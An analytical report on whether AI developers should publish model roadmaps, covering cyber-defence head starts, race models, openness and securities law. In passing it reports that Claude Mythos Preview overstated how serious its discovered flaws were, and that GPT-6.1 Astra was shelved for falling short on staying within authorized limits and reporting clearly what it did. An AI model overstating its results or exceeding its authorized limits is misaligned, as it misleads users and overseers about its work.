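Project Glasswing's launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). Those that started several weeks before the announcement had about three months with Claude Mythos Preview before the public release. The organizations added in June had a week at most, because each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. They came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare organizations,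 according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

The defenders' lead continued after June 9. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5 but passes risky cyber and biology requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Only vetted users received Mythos 5, which has some of those safeguards lifted. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also describes the public version as blocked from cybersecurity tasks.

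In its May update, Anthropic said the partners had together found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times faster than before. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. One Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and a bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

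Anthropic chose these examples, and it benefits if its model looks powerful. The model also tends to overstate how serious its discoveries are. Outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, checked 1,752 reported flaws in open-source software that the model had rated as serious. Over 90% were real, but only 62% deserved the rating. That record is still impressive. The UK's AI Security Institute separately reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks.

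Repairs went much more slowly. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had patched 75 of them. It had confirmed another 827 that it had not yet reported. Some maintainers, who are often volunteers, asked it to slow down. Anthropic said the patch count was low because many of the reports were recent, it was probably missing some patches, and maintainers were overloaded.

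The software industry usually allows 90 days between the discovery of a flaw and its publication. For a flaw found on April 7, that period would have ended on July 6, almost four weeks after Fable 5 came out. If Anthropic had released the model without the cyber restrictions, attackers could have used it while many flaws were still unfixed. A developer choosing the length of a head start should therefore consider how quickly defenders can fix flaws, since fixing them now takes longer than finding them.

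Defenders outside the programme had only the public announcement. In it, Anthropic advised them to install updates faster, require a second proof of identity at login and keep thorough logs, and admitted that none of this advice was new. A hospital could still use the announcement to get funding for these measures. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) notes that leading companies have strong reasons to adopt AI for defence, unlike less prepared organizations that run critical services. Most of Anthropic's first partners were the kind of company that would have prepared anyway. In April, R&D World cited a New York Times report that the European Commission had met Anthropic at least three times without getting access.

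Anthropic could also have given better notice of the wider release. In May it said it hoped to release models of this class "in the near future", once it had much stronger safeguards, and on June 2 it said it had yet to develop them. A week later it released Fable 5 with cruder safeguards, which sent some harmless requests to the weaker model too. Anthropic presumably knew on June 2 that this version was close, and could have told defenders so in one more sentence. But no roadmap would have predicted the export controls that followed in mid-June. Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 about two weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported.

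### A say in what companies build

Evaluators and defenders want notice so that they can do their jobs. Some people argue that everyone else is entitled to it as well.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, disagreed about California's SB 1047, but in a 2024 commentary published by the Foundation for American Innovation they argue together that people can't deliberate about AI systems they don't know exist. Secrecy would therefore undermine the democratic decisions about AI policy that AI companies say they want. They argue that an uninformed public might support foolish laws, or fail to support laws it needs. In the worst case, only a few companies and senior officials would know about systems powerful enough to change the world, a situation Kokotajlo and Ball consider incompatible with republican government.

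As a remedy, they propose that a company tell the public when it first observes that a model has reached a major new capability, as defined in the company's own safety plan. They also want legal protection for whistleblowers, and want companies to publish the goals they train models to follow and their arguments that the models are safe.

OpenAI's handling of Astra shows a weakness in that trigger. OpenAI spoke up when it could not rule out "critical" cyber capability, but a literal reading of the proposal would have let it wait until it was sure. The trigger also depends on definitions the company writes itself.

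Even a prompt announcement may not give people much influence. Astra came out 27 days after OpenAI's warning, and legislatures rarely pass a law that fast outside an emergency. Journalists could still ask questions and customers could object. But if the aim is democratic control, people need to know roughly what companies expect to build over the next few years, much more than they need the name and release month of the next model. A long-range goal such as OpenAI's for automated research may help public debate more than a detailed product schedule.

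In an article on the dangers of AI models before deployment, METR argues that companies developing powerful models in secret impose risks on the public without its knowledge or consent. Crash tests before a car goes on sale make sense because the main danger is to the people who use it. A powerful AI model can endanger people who have never heard of it, since someone could steal it or misuse it inside the company. The risk of theft remains even if the company stops using the model, because it still has the weights.

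METR compares this with research on dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where governments require strong security long before deployment. The comparison is a good argument for security rules but a weaker one for public roadmaps, because people living near a pathogen laboratory rely on inspectors to make it safe and don't expect a schedule of its experiments. METR accepts that secrecy gives a model some protection from thieves. It also says responsible disclosure doesn't have to be immediate, just as researchers give a software company time to fix a flaw before they publish it.

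Its example of image generators is more persuasive. If people know that unreleased models can produce convincing photographs of events that never happened, they can be suspicious of such pictures before the tools spread. They don't need to know which company has the model or how it works. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly recommends that teachers, journalists and governments keep telling the public what advanced AI can do, and that companies release models in stages so that society has more time to adapt.

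### What has to be public

Professional evaluators would keep most of the benefits of advance notice if the developer told them in confidence. METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and evaluators who get early access could get early notice the same way. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) proposes that companies tell government AI safety institutes about early signs of dangerous capabilities as soon as they find them, and that the institutes share this information with each other. Defenders need access to the model or its findings, and publishing details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers.

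Confidential notice reaches only people the developer or government has chosen, so a university team with a good idea for a test learns of the model only when the public does. Confidentiality also makes test results harder to trust. OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

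Public notice is necessary for anyone who can't be on a private notification list, including most schools, small hospitals, independent researchers and voters. It can leave out a lot, but vagueness about what a model will be able to do does more harm than vagueness about the date. Although OpenAI's December 2025 planning assumption about cyber had no date or model name, a security team could tell what to prepare for. A statement that a "much smarter" model will arrive in the coming months gives an approximate date but is almost useless, because an evaluator can't build a test for "smarter".

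Approximate dates can still mislead. On June 2, 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. OpenAI released Astra three months later, though it kept the strongest cyber abilities for trusted testers. This doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because the forecast was about many companies. But a hospital that had taken six months as the minimum would have expected more time to prepare than it had.

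### Advertising and alarm

A forecast that a model will be dangerous also implies that it will be impressive. OpenAI initially withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos in 2026. A cynic could call the Mythos restriction excellent advertising, since about two months later Anthropic was selling Fable 5 at double the price of its Opus models.

The warning could still be true even though it probably helped sales. People who don't work for the developer should be allowed to check it. Mozilla's repairs and the UK institute's tests are much better evidence than the developer's description in a press release. A roadmap has no such evidence when it first appears, so the developer should say what result would prove the roadmap wrong and what it expects the model to do badly.

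Forecasts can also frighten people. After the Mythos announcement, the governor of the Bank of England warned that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber-risk world open". Such alarm is useful if it leads banks to replace old software. But if companies issue warnings like this every few months and nothing happens, people will stop listening, even when they should act. Developers can reduce this risk by giving a probability and practical advice with each warning, and by saying publicly when a feared capability fails to appear.

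Keeping quiet doesn't reliably prevent alarm either. The draft about Mythos leaked before Anthropic was ready to tell most defenders what to do about the model.

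## What competitors and rival states learn

Anthropic's competitors could read the leaked draft about Mythos as easily as any hospital could. But competitors and rival states already know a good deal about a developer's plans, so a roadmap does harm only to the extent that they learn something new from it.

### What rivals can already work out

The table ranks the contents of a roadmap from least to most useful to a rival. The ranking is a judgement and might not hold for a particular roadmap.

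| Content | What a rival can learn without it | What the roadmap adds |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | Leaks, executives' hints and the usual gap between releases suggest a date to within a month or two | The exact week, which helps a rival time its own launch |
| Compute | Satellite images, building permits and announced chip deals show total capacity | How much goes to one model, and when |
| Capability target | The current model and recent trends show roughly what comes next | Where the developer expects to beat the trend |
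| Research direction | Job adverts, papers and departing staff give partial clues | Which of its bets the developer thinks are paying off |
| Method | Departing staff remember much of it | Possibly months of work, though a roadmap has no need to include it |

Outsiders know most about compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a free database of large AI data centres. At launch it covered 13 American sites with the computing power of about 2.5 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), or roughly 15% of the AI computing delivered worldwide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its analysts find sites through company announcements, news and social media. They then estimate each site's power, computing capacity and cost from satellite images and permits, including images of cooling equipment and permits for gas turbines. TechSpot reports that they estimated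 the power of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio at 691 megawatts and its cost at $18 billion. Competitors can also buy information. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells a similar model to private companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

Rivals also get this information early. Data centers take between just over one year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). *AI data centers will need huge amounts of power* (2025) reports Epoch AI's November 2025 estimates that xAI's Colossus 2 would have the computing power of 1.4 million H100s in 2026, and that Meta's Hyperion and Microsoft's Fairwater would each reach 5 million by early 2028.

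A rival can use the Colossus figure to work out a ceiling on the training compute for xAI's next model. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second. If the chips run at 40% of their maximum, the whole site could do about 4 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. A single training run will get only part of that. If the rival guesses between 5% and 50%, its estimate will range from 2 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^27 FLOP. A roadmap that gave the true figure would remove this tenfold uncertainty, which would help the rival estimate xAI's costs but wouldn't help it train a model.

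A hostile government can find a cluster's building on a public map, but the map doesn't show when the weights of a valuable model will be inside. A thief or saboteur could learn when to try from a roadmap that named the cluster and the training dates. The case for telling only a government is therefore stronger for the cluster's location than for anything else on Belfield's list.

Knowing a release date helps rivals less than companies seem to think. At the recent pace of releases, a rival that always expects a leading lab's next model within two months will usually be right. In early September 2026, 钛媒体's *模型发布当天就过时* reported three launches in two days, with one model overtaken in five hours. A model can't be trained in five hours, so the rival's must have been nearly ready, and advance notice of the date might have helped only with publicity.

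Research direction is more sensitive than expected capabilities. OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without publishing how it had trained it. DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, about four months later. DeepSeek may have been working on the idea already, but knowing that an approach works is a great help to a developer deciding whether to commit a large part of its compute. A roadmap would give competitors that sort of help if it included the sentence "we are putting most of our reinforcement learning into long-running scientific work, because early results are excellent", and far less if it stated that the next model may be much better at biology.

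### Racing to the precipice

A roadmap can also do harm by showing both sides that the race is close, even if it doesn't help a rival build anything. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the standard model of this problem.

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, µ. Each then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

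A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. The team gets 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, while at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. They did this for three information conditions: teams know nobody's capability, not even their own; they know only their own; or they know everyone's. With n teams, the equilibrium safety levels (never more than 1) are

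$$s_{\text{none}} = \frac{\mu}{en}, \qquad s_{\text{private}} = \frac{x}{en-e+1}, \qquad s_{\text{public}} = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

where x is a team's own capability and Δ is the gap between the best team and the second best. The last formula gives the safety level of the leader, who always wins in that condition.

With two teams, maximum enmity (e = 1) and µ = 2, both teams choose complete safety if neither knows anything, so the probability of disaster is zero. A team that gave up a tenth of its safety would raise its chance of winning by about five percentage points, but it would also add a 10% risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss roughly cancel out, so it has no reason to take the risk.

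If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to half that capability. A team with a capability of 1.6 chooses 0.8, and a team with 0.4 chooses 0.2, because a weak team has little chance of winning unless it takes risks. The stronger team always wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3 and the probability of disaster is 33%.

Now suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, which are 1.6 and 1.4. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the laggard could win with a level just below 0.6, and it would, because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.2, at which point the laggard can't overtake it even with no precautions. The probability of disaster is then 80%, compared with 20% if the capabilities had been private. But if the laggard's capability were 0.4, the leader could be completely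 safe and still win, and the risk would fall from 20% to zero. Publicity therefore makes lopsided races safer and close races much more dangerous. When capabilities are public, the risk averages 42% over all possible pairs of teams.

The formulas give quite different answers for other races:

| Teams | µ | Enmity | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
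| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

As skill becomes more important, private races become safe faster than public ones (second row). A private race is dangerous only if both teams happen to be weak. It is more common for the teams to be close in skill, which is enough to make a public race dangerous. Public races are safer in the fourth row, where cutting corners matters more than skill and enmity is moderate.

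Two results in the table weaken this model as an argument for secrecy. Halving enmity in the first race cuts the risk when capabilities are public from 42% to 23%, more than twice the reduction that secrecy achieves. With five teams, keeping capabilities private makes little difference to the risk, and frontier AI has more than two serious competitors.

The safest condition, in which no developer knows even its own capabilities, is also no longer available. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to it, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Today's developers constantly test their models, so secrecy could at best produce the private condition, in which each developer knows only its own capabilities.

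### What happens when luck matters

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption. In their model, two states race to build a dangerous military technology, and state i beats state j with probability

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{\exp(mk_i)}{\exp(mk_i) + \exp(mk_j)}$$

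Here k is capability minus safety, as before, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state that leads by 0.2 in k wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6, and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the states behave as they would in the 2013 model.

This change can reverse the result. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is riskier than private information only when m is above about 6. When a tiny lead decides the race, two states that know they are close have a strong reason to give up safety for that lead. They gain little from doing so when luck matters more, and they quickly become more careful. States that don't know how close they are change their behaviour less. Public information is therefore safer in less decisive races, mainly because it shows weak states that they have little to gain from taking risks.

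Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's safety matters, for example because both sides run dangerous tests, every information condition becomes more dangerous, because each side bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. This version seems closer to AI development, since a developer in second place can also lose control of a model.

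It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Commercially, it doesn't look very decisive. The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reports that investors expect the lead to change hands repeatedly as new models come out. But if a developer could use its best model to automate its research and pull away from everyone else, a lead of a few months might decide the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive towards the end, and note that American, Soviet and German physicists were still publishing major results on nuclear fission early in the race for the bomb. The right disclosure policy could therefore change between 2026 and 2028.

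Companies' beliefs about decisiveness also matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can make a race more dangerous than necessary. Their example, the excitement over large language models, is less convincing now, but the mechanism is plausible. This is another reason for a roadmap to give ranges and probabilities instead of confident dates.

None of these models fits a roadmap very well. In the public condition, everyone learns everyone's true capability, whereas a roadmap is one company's uncertain statement about itself, and its rivals may disclose nothing. Emery-Xu and colleagues list voluntary disclosure, spying and agreements between rivals as subjects for later work.

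### Bostrom on kinds of openness

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) asks which kinds of openness would be good for the world. The answer depends on what a developer is open about.

Openness about science and source code is the most worrying kind in the long run. If every developer has the same algorithms, only compute and data separate them, so more of them stay near the front. A leader may then be unable to pause. Bostrom imagines a developer that needs six more months to build and test a way of controlling a finished AI. With a comfortable lead it can take the time, but in a tight race the delay may let a less careful developer overtake it. It also can't adopt any safety measure that makes its AI slower or weaker without risking its lead.

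Openness about safety techniques is good as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. Openness about goals and governance is generally good too, because competitors who expect to share in a rival's success have less reason to rush, which in the race model means lower enmity. Bostrom suggests developers could go further by owning shares in each other or pledging to collaborate.

Capabilities and expectations, which make up most of a roadmap, fall in between. People who know what is coming can prepare for it without technical details. But Bostrom notes that in the race model, openness about capabilities makes matters worse even if it doesn't help rivals with design. Supporters of roadmaps often say that a roadmap reveals no secrets, which is a good reply to the worry about science and code but doesn't address the worry about a race.

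Governments can use the same information. Bostrom expected that openness about capabilities would help a government see when to take control of a leading project. The US government was already intervening in releases in July 2026, when *OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release* (2026) reported that Chinese authorities had met leading technology companies to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. An American roadmap that forecast a large jump in hacking ability could help officials in Beijing argue for such restrictions, or for spending more on catching up.

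### When secrecy makes a race worse

In October 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. It wasn't true, but Washington could not check. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, so the United States hurried to build its own. When the United States discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing what it had.

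Secrecy can have the same effect as a boast. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Because Germany's work was secret, the Allies could imagine a German lead that didn't exist. AI companies know more about each other than the Allies knew about Germany, but a company that sees a rival go quiet can still wonder what the rival is hiding.

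*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds that rivals can draw opposite conclusions from the same uncertainty, so what one side considers sensible hedging can look like aggression to the other. A developer that suddenly doubles its computing capacity might be preparing to serve more customers or to automate its research. Rivals can't tell which from satellite images, but they could learn it from a sentence in a roadmap if they believed it.

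Knowing the size of the gap can also help rivals make a deal. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that if the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard waits to use a risky technology until it has caught up. In both cases, each side needs some idea of what the other can do to judge its own position.

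The historical evidence is mixed. The public launch of Sputnik in 1957 led President Eisenhower to speed up an American satellite programme that had been a low priority. By contrast, South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race. Even reassuring news about a rival may not slow development, since the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose.

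Khrushchev's missile boast resembled a bad roadmap in being an exaggerated public claim about capability that nobody could check. A developer that oversells its next model to impress investors may frighten rivals into racing to match capabilities it doesn't have.

### Removing the prize

If secrecy causes races, one answer is to end it. AI 2040, a plan by the AI Futures Project, proposes the most thorough version of this. The plan assumes the United States and China have agreed to slow AI development and keep it safe.

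The plan's favoured option is "total research transparency". Companies would do all frontier research in special data centres that American and Chinese inspectors monitor. Model weights, much of the training data and some other sensitive material would stay inside. The public could see nearly everything else almost immediately, including the code, experiments and training runs. Anyone could buy computing time in the data centres, run experiments on a half-trained model and watch its loss fall.

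To make the weights harder to steal, the plan limits all outgoing data to about one megabyte a second. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, could still get out in about 12 days if nobody noticed what the data was. The limit therefore has to be combined with the public record of everything that leaves.

The plan compares this option with two stricter ones and guesses what share of new algorithms would leak under each:

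- about 67% under total research transparency
- about 47% under "filtered" transparency, where inspectors release redacted reports and researchers go home at night
- about 14% under "algorithmic security", where researchers and inspectors must stay on site and can't communicate with anyone outside

Its authors, who say they aren't security experts, call these very rough guesses and invite experts to make better forecasts. The middle figure is still interesting because filtered transparency would be far stricter than anything an AI company does now, yet the authors expect almost half of the algorithms to leak, mostly in people's heads. If they are even roughly right, companies today have fewer secrets to protect than they think.

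The authors choose the option most likely to leak information because they fear bad regulation more than covert projects. Outside experts could check a company's safety arguments, and officials would no longer depend on advice from the people they regulate. Companies would also have less reason to race. For instance, many researchers would like models to keep reasoning in readable language so that people can monitor them. A company might still abandon this to get ahead of its competitors, but it would gain much less if they could all copy the new method at once.

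The paper also acknowledges some serious drawbacks. As with other disclosure rules, a company might avoid safety tests that could embarrass it. Leading companies and much of the US government would probably oppose the idea, and secret projects elsewhere would benefit from the published algorithms.

A smaller proposal from 2026, called internal model transparency, would keep the algorithms secret but share the models. Once a developer began using a model in its own work, it would have to offer the model to researchers at other labs. Suppose Anthropic has the best coding model and would normally use it to overtake Google DeepMind in scientific research. Under this rule, DeepMind could use the same coding model and combine it with its own scientific data. Anthropic would gain less from automating research, so it would have less reason to rush into it. Rival labs could also find dangerous behaviour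 that the developer had missed.

The rule could start in one country, and checking compliance would mostly mean confirming that the model on offer was the one the developer used itself. That may be hard, because a developer could offer a weakened version or charge an absurd price. The proposal's author also accepts that the rule would probably speed up AI progress at first, by bringing lagging companies back into the race. Companies don't want to give rivals this access voluntarily. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access to Claude because OpenAI staff were using Claude Code ahead of GPT-5's release.

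Both proposals weaken the race by giving away what competitors are racing for. A roadmap only announces that someone is pursuing it, and leaves the secret methods as valuable as before. AI 2040 says that partial transparency would do much less than total transparency to remove the incentive to race, so a roadmap should not be expected to bring a proportionate share of the benefit.

### Do developers change their schedules?

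The race models assume that companies respond to what they learn about each other, but there is less public evidence for this than one might expect.

The best-known case began when Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. About two weeks later, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, moving resources to ChatGPT and delaying other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that Fidji Simo, the company's head of applications, told reporters the model was not a direct result of the code red. But according to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, some employees had reportedly asked for more time to improve it.

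OpenAI changed its advertising schedule because of a rival, and whether it also changed the model's release schedule is disputed. Simo may well have been right that the date never moved, but Gemini 3 may well have kept the company from listening to the employees who wanted a delay, which a release calendar would not show.

The other good candidate is Anthropic. On September 12, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. A week later, The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter the success of GPT-6 Astra. Astra then accounted for about 13% of the business spending on AI tracked by the expenses company Ramp, compared with about 8% for Claude Fable. According to the report, Anthropic was evaluating the new model's safety as part of the decision. Anthropic declined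 to comment. The report shows that Anthropic was under pressure, but not that it moved a release date.

There is better evidence of delays for other reasons. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer. The public launch slipped to July 9. Later that year, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, and launched the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol instead. 梁 (2026), in *你放假，AI在进化*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that Astra had fallen short on staying within its authorized limits and on telling users clearly what it had done. If competition had overridden OpenAI's safety standards, the company would have released Astra anyway.

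In the two cases that involve a rival, the trigger was a finished model that customers were already using. There seems to be no well-documented case of a leading developer changing a model's release date because a competitor had published a plan. This is weak evidence that roadmaps are harmless, because few detailed roadmaps have been published and companies have good reasons to deny reacting to them. But it does suggest that most of the competitive pressure comes from products, which developers will release whether or not they publish roadmaps.

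### What a roadmap adds to the race

Publishing a roadmap probably adds little risk for most frontier developers. Their rivals can test each new model every few weeks, so they already know roughly how far ahead or behind they are. A roadmap might give them a few more months' warning of what is coming. It would help them build something only if it revealed a method or a promising line of research. The readers who most need a roadmap, such as hospitals and evaluators, don't need either of those details.

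If a developer's internal model is far ahead of anything it has released, rivals could learn something from a roadmap that they couldn't learn from its products. According to the race models, revealing a big lead could make the race less intense, while revealing a narrow one could intensify it. The developer can't be sure which it has, because it can't see its rivals' internal models either. This is a good reason to tell a government first, as Charnock and colleagues suggest for some information about internal use.

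It would also help if several developers published on the same day. A company that goes first gives its rivals information and gets none in return, which is presumably one reason so few do it. If all the developers disclosed the same few things, such as a range for compute and the dangerous capabilities they expect, none would give the others much of an advantage. Competition law limits how far companies can coordinate on release dates and prices, so it would be safer for a regulator to set the publication date and the questions developers answer.

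A roadmap can also promise caution, which is hard to achieve according to race models. In the model, a leader that announced a high safety level in a close race would invite the laggard to undercut it. An unconditional promise to delay an AI model for as long as testing requires is therefore most believable from a company with a comfortable lead. A company without one could make part of its promise conditional, for example by promising to pause large training runs for three months after a certain test result if its main competitors agree to do the same. Rivals would then know that they could slow down without handing over the lead. Amodei's call for a slower pace would have been easier to act on if it had included such terms.

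## Customers, investors and the law on statements about future products

When a developer promises to delay its next model for testing, its audience includes customers and shareholders as well as rivals. Customers and shareholders may spend money because of the promise, and some of them can sue if it was false. Other industries have dealt with this problem for decades. Economists use the term "preannouncement" for a public statement about a product made well before anyone can buy it.

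### Why companies announce products early

Announcing a product before it is available, or preannouncing it, persuades some buyers to wait. This helps a company whose customers would otherwise have bought from a rival, and it can decide which product survives. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) studied goods that become more useful as more people use compatible ones. Suppose ten offices a month choose a document format, and a better format is six months away. Without an announcement, sixty offices choose the old format. The first office that could choose the new one would have nobody to exchange files with, so it may choose the old one too, and the better format fails. If the maker announces the new format early and forty of the sixty offices wait, it starts with forty users and may take over. Those forty gain, but everyone already using the old format is stranded.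 The paper therefore found that preannouncements could leave society better or worse off.

Announcing a future product hurts a company when customers wait for it instead of buying the company's own current product. The standard example is Osborne Computer, which talked about its next machines in 1983 before they were ready, lost orders for the one it was selling, and went bankrupt that September. People still disagree about how much the announcement contributed to the bankruptcy.

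Both effects should be weaker for AI models. Two companies can use different models and still exchange files. Most customers also pay by the month or by the token, so they can use today's model and switch when a better one comes out. A company spending $50,000 a month on a model would gain little by going without it until a new one arrives in the autumn. But a hospital about to spend six months and $2 million checking that a model reads scans safely might have to repeat much of that work for the next one. Customers like the hospital benefit most from a roadmap, and they are also the most likely to delay their orders because of it.

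Announcing a product early may also deter rivals from entering the market. In *Truth or Consequences* (2001), Bayus, Jain and Rao studied 123 software products that companies had announced in advance between 1985 and 1995, and found that 47% arrived more than three months late. Ordinary optimism could explain the delays, but they argued that some of the products were vaporware, meaning that companies had deliberately promised them early to keep competitors out.

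*Vaporware* (2008), a theoretical study, concludes that misleading product announcements are worthwhile only for a company with a small market share and a big improvement to promise. Dominant companies, which people tend to suspect of this, have the most current sales to lose when buyers wait. If that is right, a developer in fifth place has more reason to oversell its next model than the leader has. The record of missed dates for AI models is too short to test this.

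Announcements can also attract competitors. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* considers an established company and a potential rival that each have only a private estimate of whether a new kind of product will sell. An announcement may scare the rival off, or the rival may infer from it that a well-informed company thinks the market is worth entering.

Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2010), in *Vaporware* (a different paper with the same title), argue that reputation can make preannouncements credible even though they are easy to make. A company that will have more products to announce later risks its credibility by exaggerating now, so its statements carry some information. Frontier developers release models every couple of months, which ought to make them more careful than a company with one product. But customers can judge whether a company did what it said only if its statements were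 specific.

Investors respond to how specific an announcement is. Prasad Mishra and Bhabra (2001), in *Assessing the economic worth of new product pre‐announcement signals*, found that share prices rose after announcements that contained evidence and were hard to reverse, but did not react to bluffs. Sorescu, Shankar and Kushwaha (2007) weighed the possible gains for shareholders, such as deterring competitors, against the risk of broken promises. Hendricks and Singhal (1997) studied 101 companies that had missed a product's introduction date and found that announcing the delay cut their market value by 5.25% on average. The same percentage of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation would be about $79 billion, though a study of much smaller companies in the last century is a poor guide to what would happen.

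Investors are much worse at judging whether the product will be any good. Michigan State University's *Stock market fails to predict product performance* (2017) describes research on 208 vehicles that car makers announced in advance between 2001 and 2014. The market's first reaction predicted the vehicle's later performance 48% to 55% of the time, about as well as a coin toss. Investors have over a century of experience with cars, so there's little reason to expect them to do better with an unfinished AI model.

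### Nvidia's chip roadmap

Unlike AI developers, Nvidia publishes the names and planned dates of its main products years in advance. At its conference in March 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, listed the company's main AI chips through 2028: Blackwell Ultra for the second half of 2025, Vera Rubin for the second half of 2026, Rubin Ultra for the second half of 2027 and Feynman for 2028.

Nvidia does this because its customers have to build around its chips. It expected one rack of Rubin Ultra hardware to draw 600 kilowatts, about five times as much as its racks at the time. Anyone designing a data centre in 2025 needed to know that before ordering cooling equipment and applying for a grid connection. Suppliers of memory and other parts also have to plan. And because demand for Nvidia's chips has exceeded supply, a customer that waits for the next one may lose its place in the queue,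 which protects Nvidia from the fall in sales that Osborne suffered.

A chip maker also knows more about its future products than an AI developer, who may not know before training a model whether it will be good at biology. Chip engineers choose the number of processors and the amount of memory, then simulate the design before manufacturing it. They can still miss problems, and a design flaw delayed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 2024.

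Most of these reasons don't apply to AI models. A customer doesn't need a new building to use GPT-6.1 instead of GPT-6. Late test results can stop a release altogether. A rival chip maker needs years to design a response to Nvidia's plans, but a rival AI developer may have a model nearly ready.

Some parts of a model roadmap do resemble a chip roadmap. A developer decides for itself how long it will support a model, where it will store customers' data and roughly how much computing capacity it will sell. It could publish these plans two years ahead with little risk of embarrassment, and large customers would find them useful.

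### Securities law

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives companies with shares on an American exchange a "safe harbour" for forward-looking statements, which include plans for products. If a forecast turns out wrong and investors sue, the company is protected if it labelled the statement as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings about the important things that might make it wrong. It is also protected if the investors fail to prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. The safe harbour applies only to private lawsuits, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can still bring a case.

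Boilerplate does not count as a meaningful warning. In 2015 a federal appeals court in Washington allowed investors to proceed with a lawsuit against Harman, a maker of car electronics. Harman had warned them in general terms about the risks to its forecasts, but hadn't mentioned a stock of ageing navigation devices that, according to the investors, was already a problem. Similarly, if a developer in OpenAI's position in August 2026, with its largest training run on hold, published a release date and added that safety tests "could" cause delays, it would be warning about something that had already happened.

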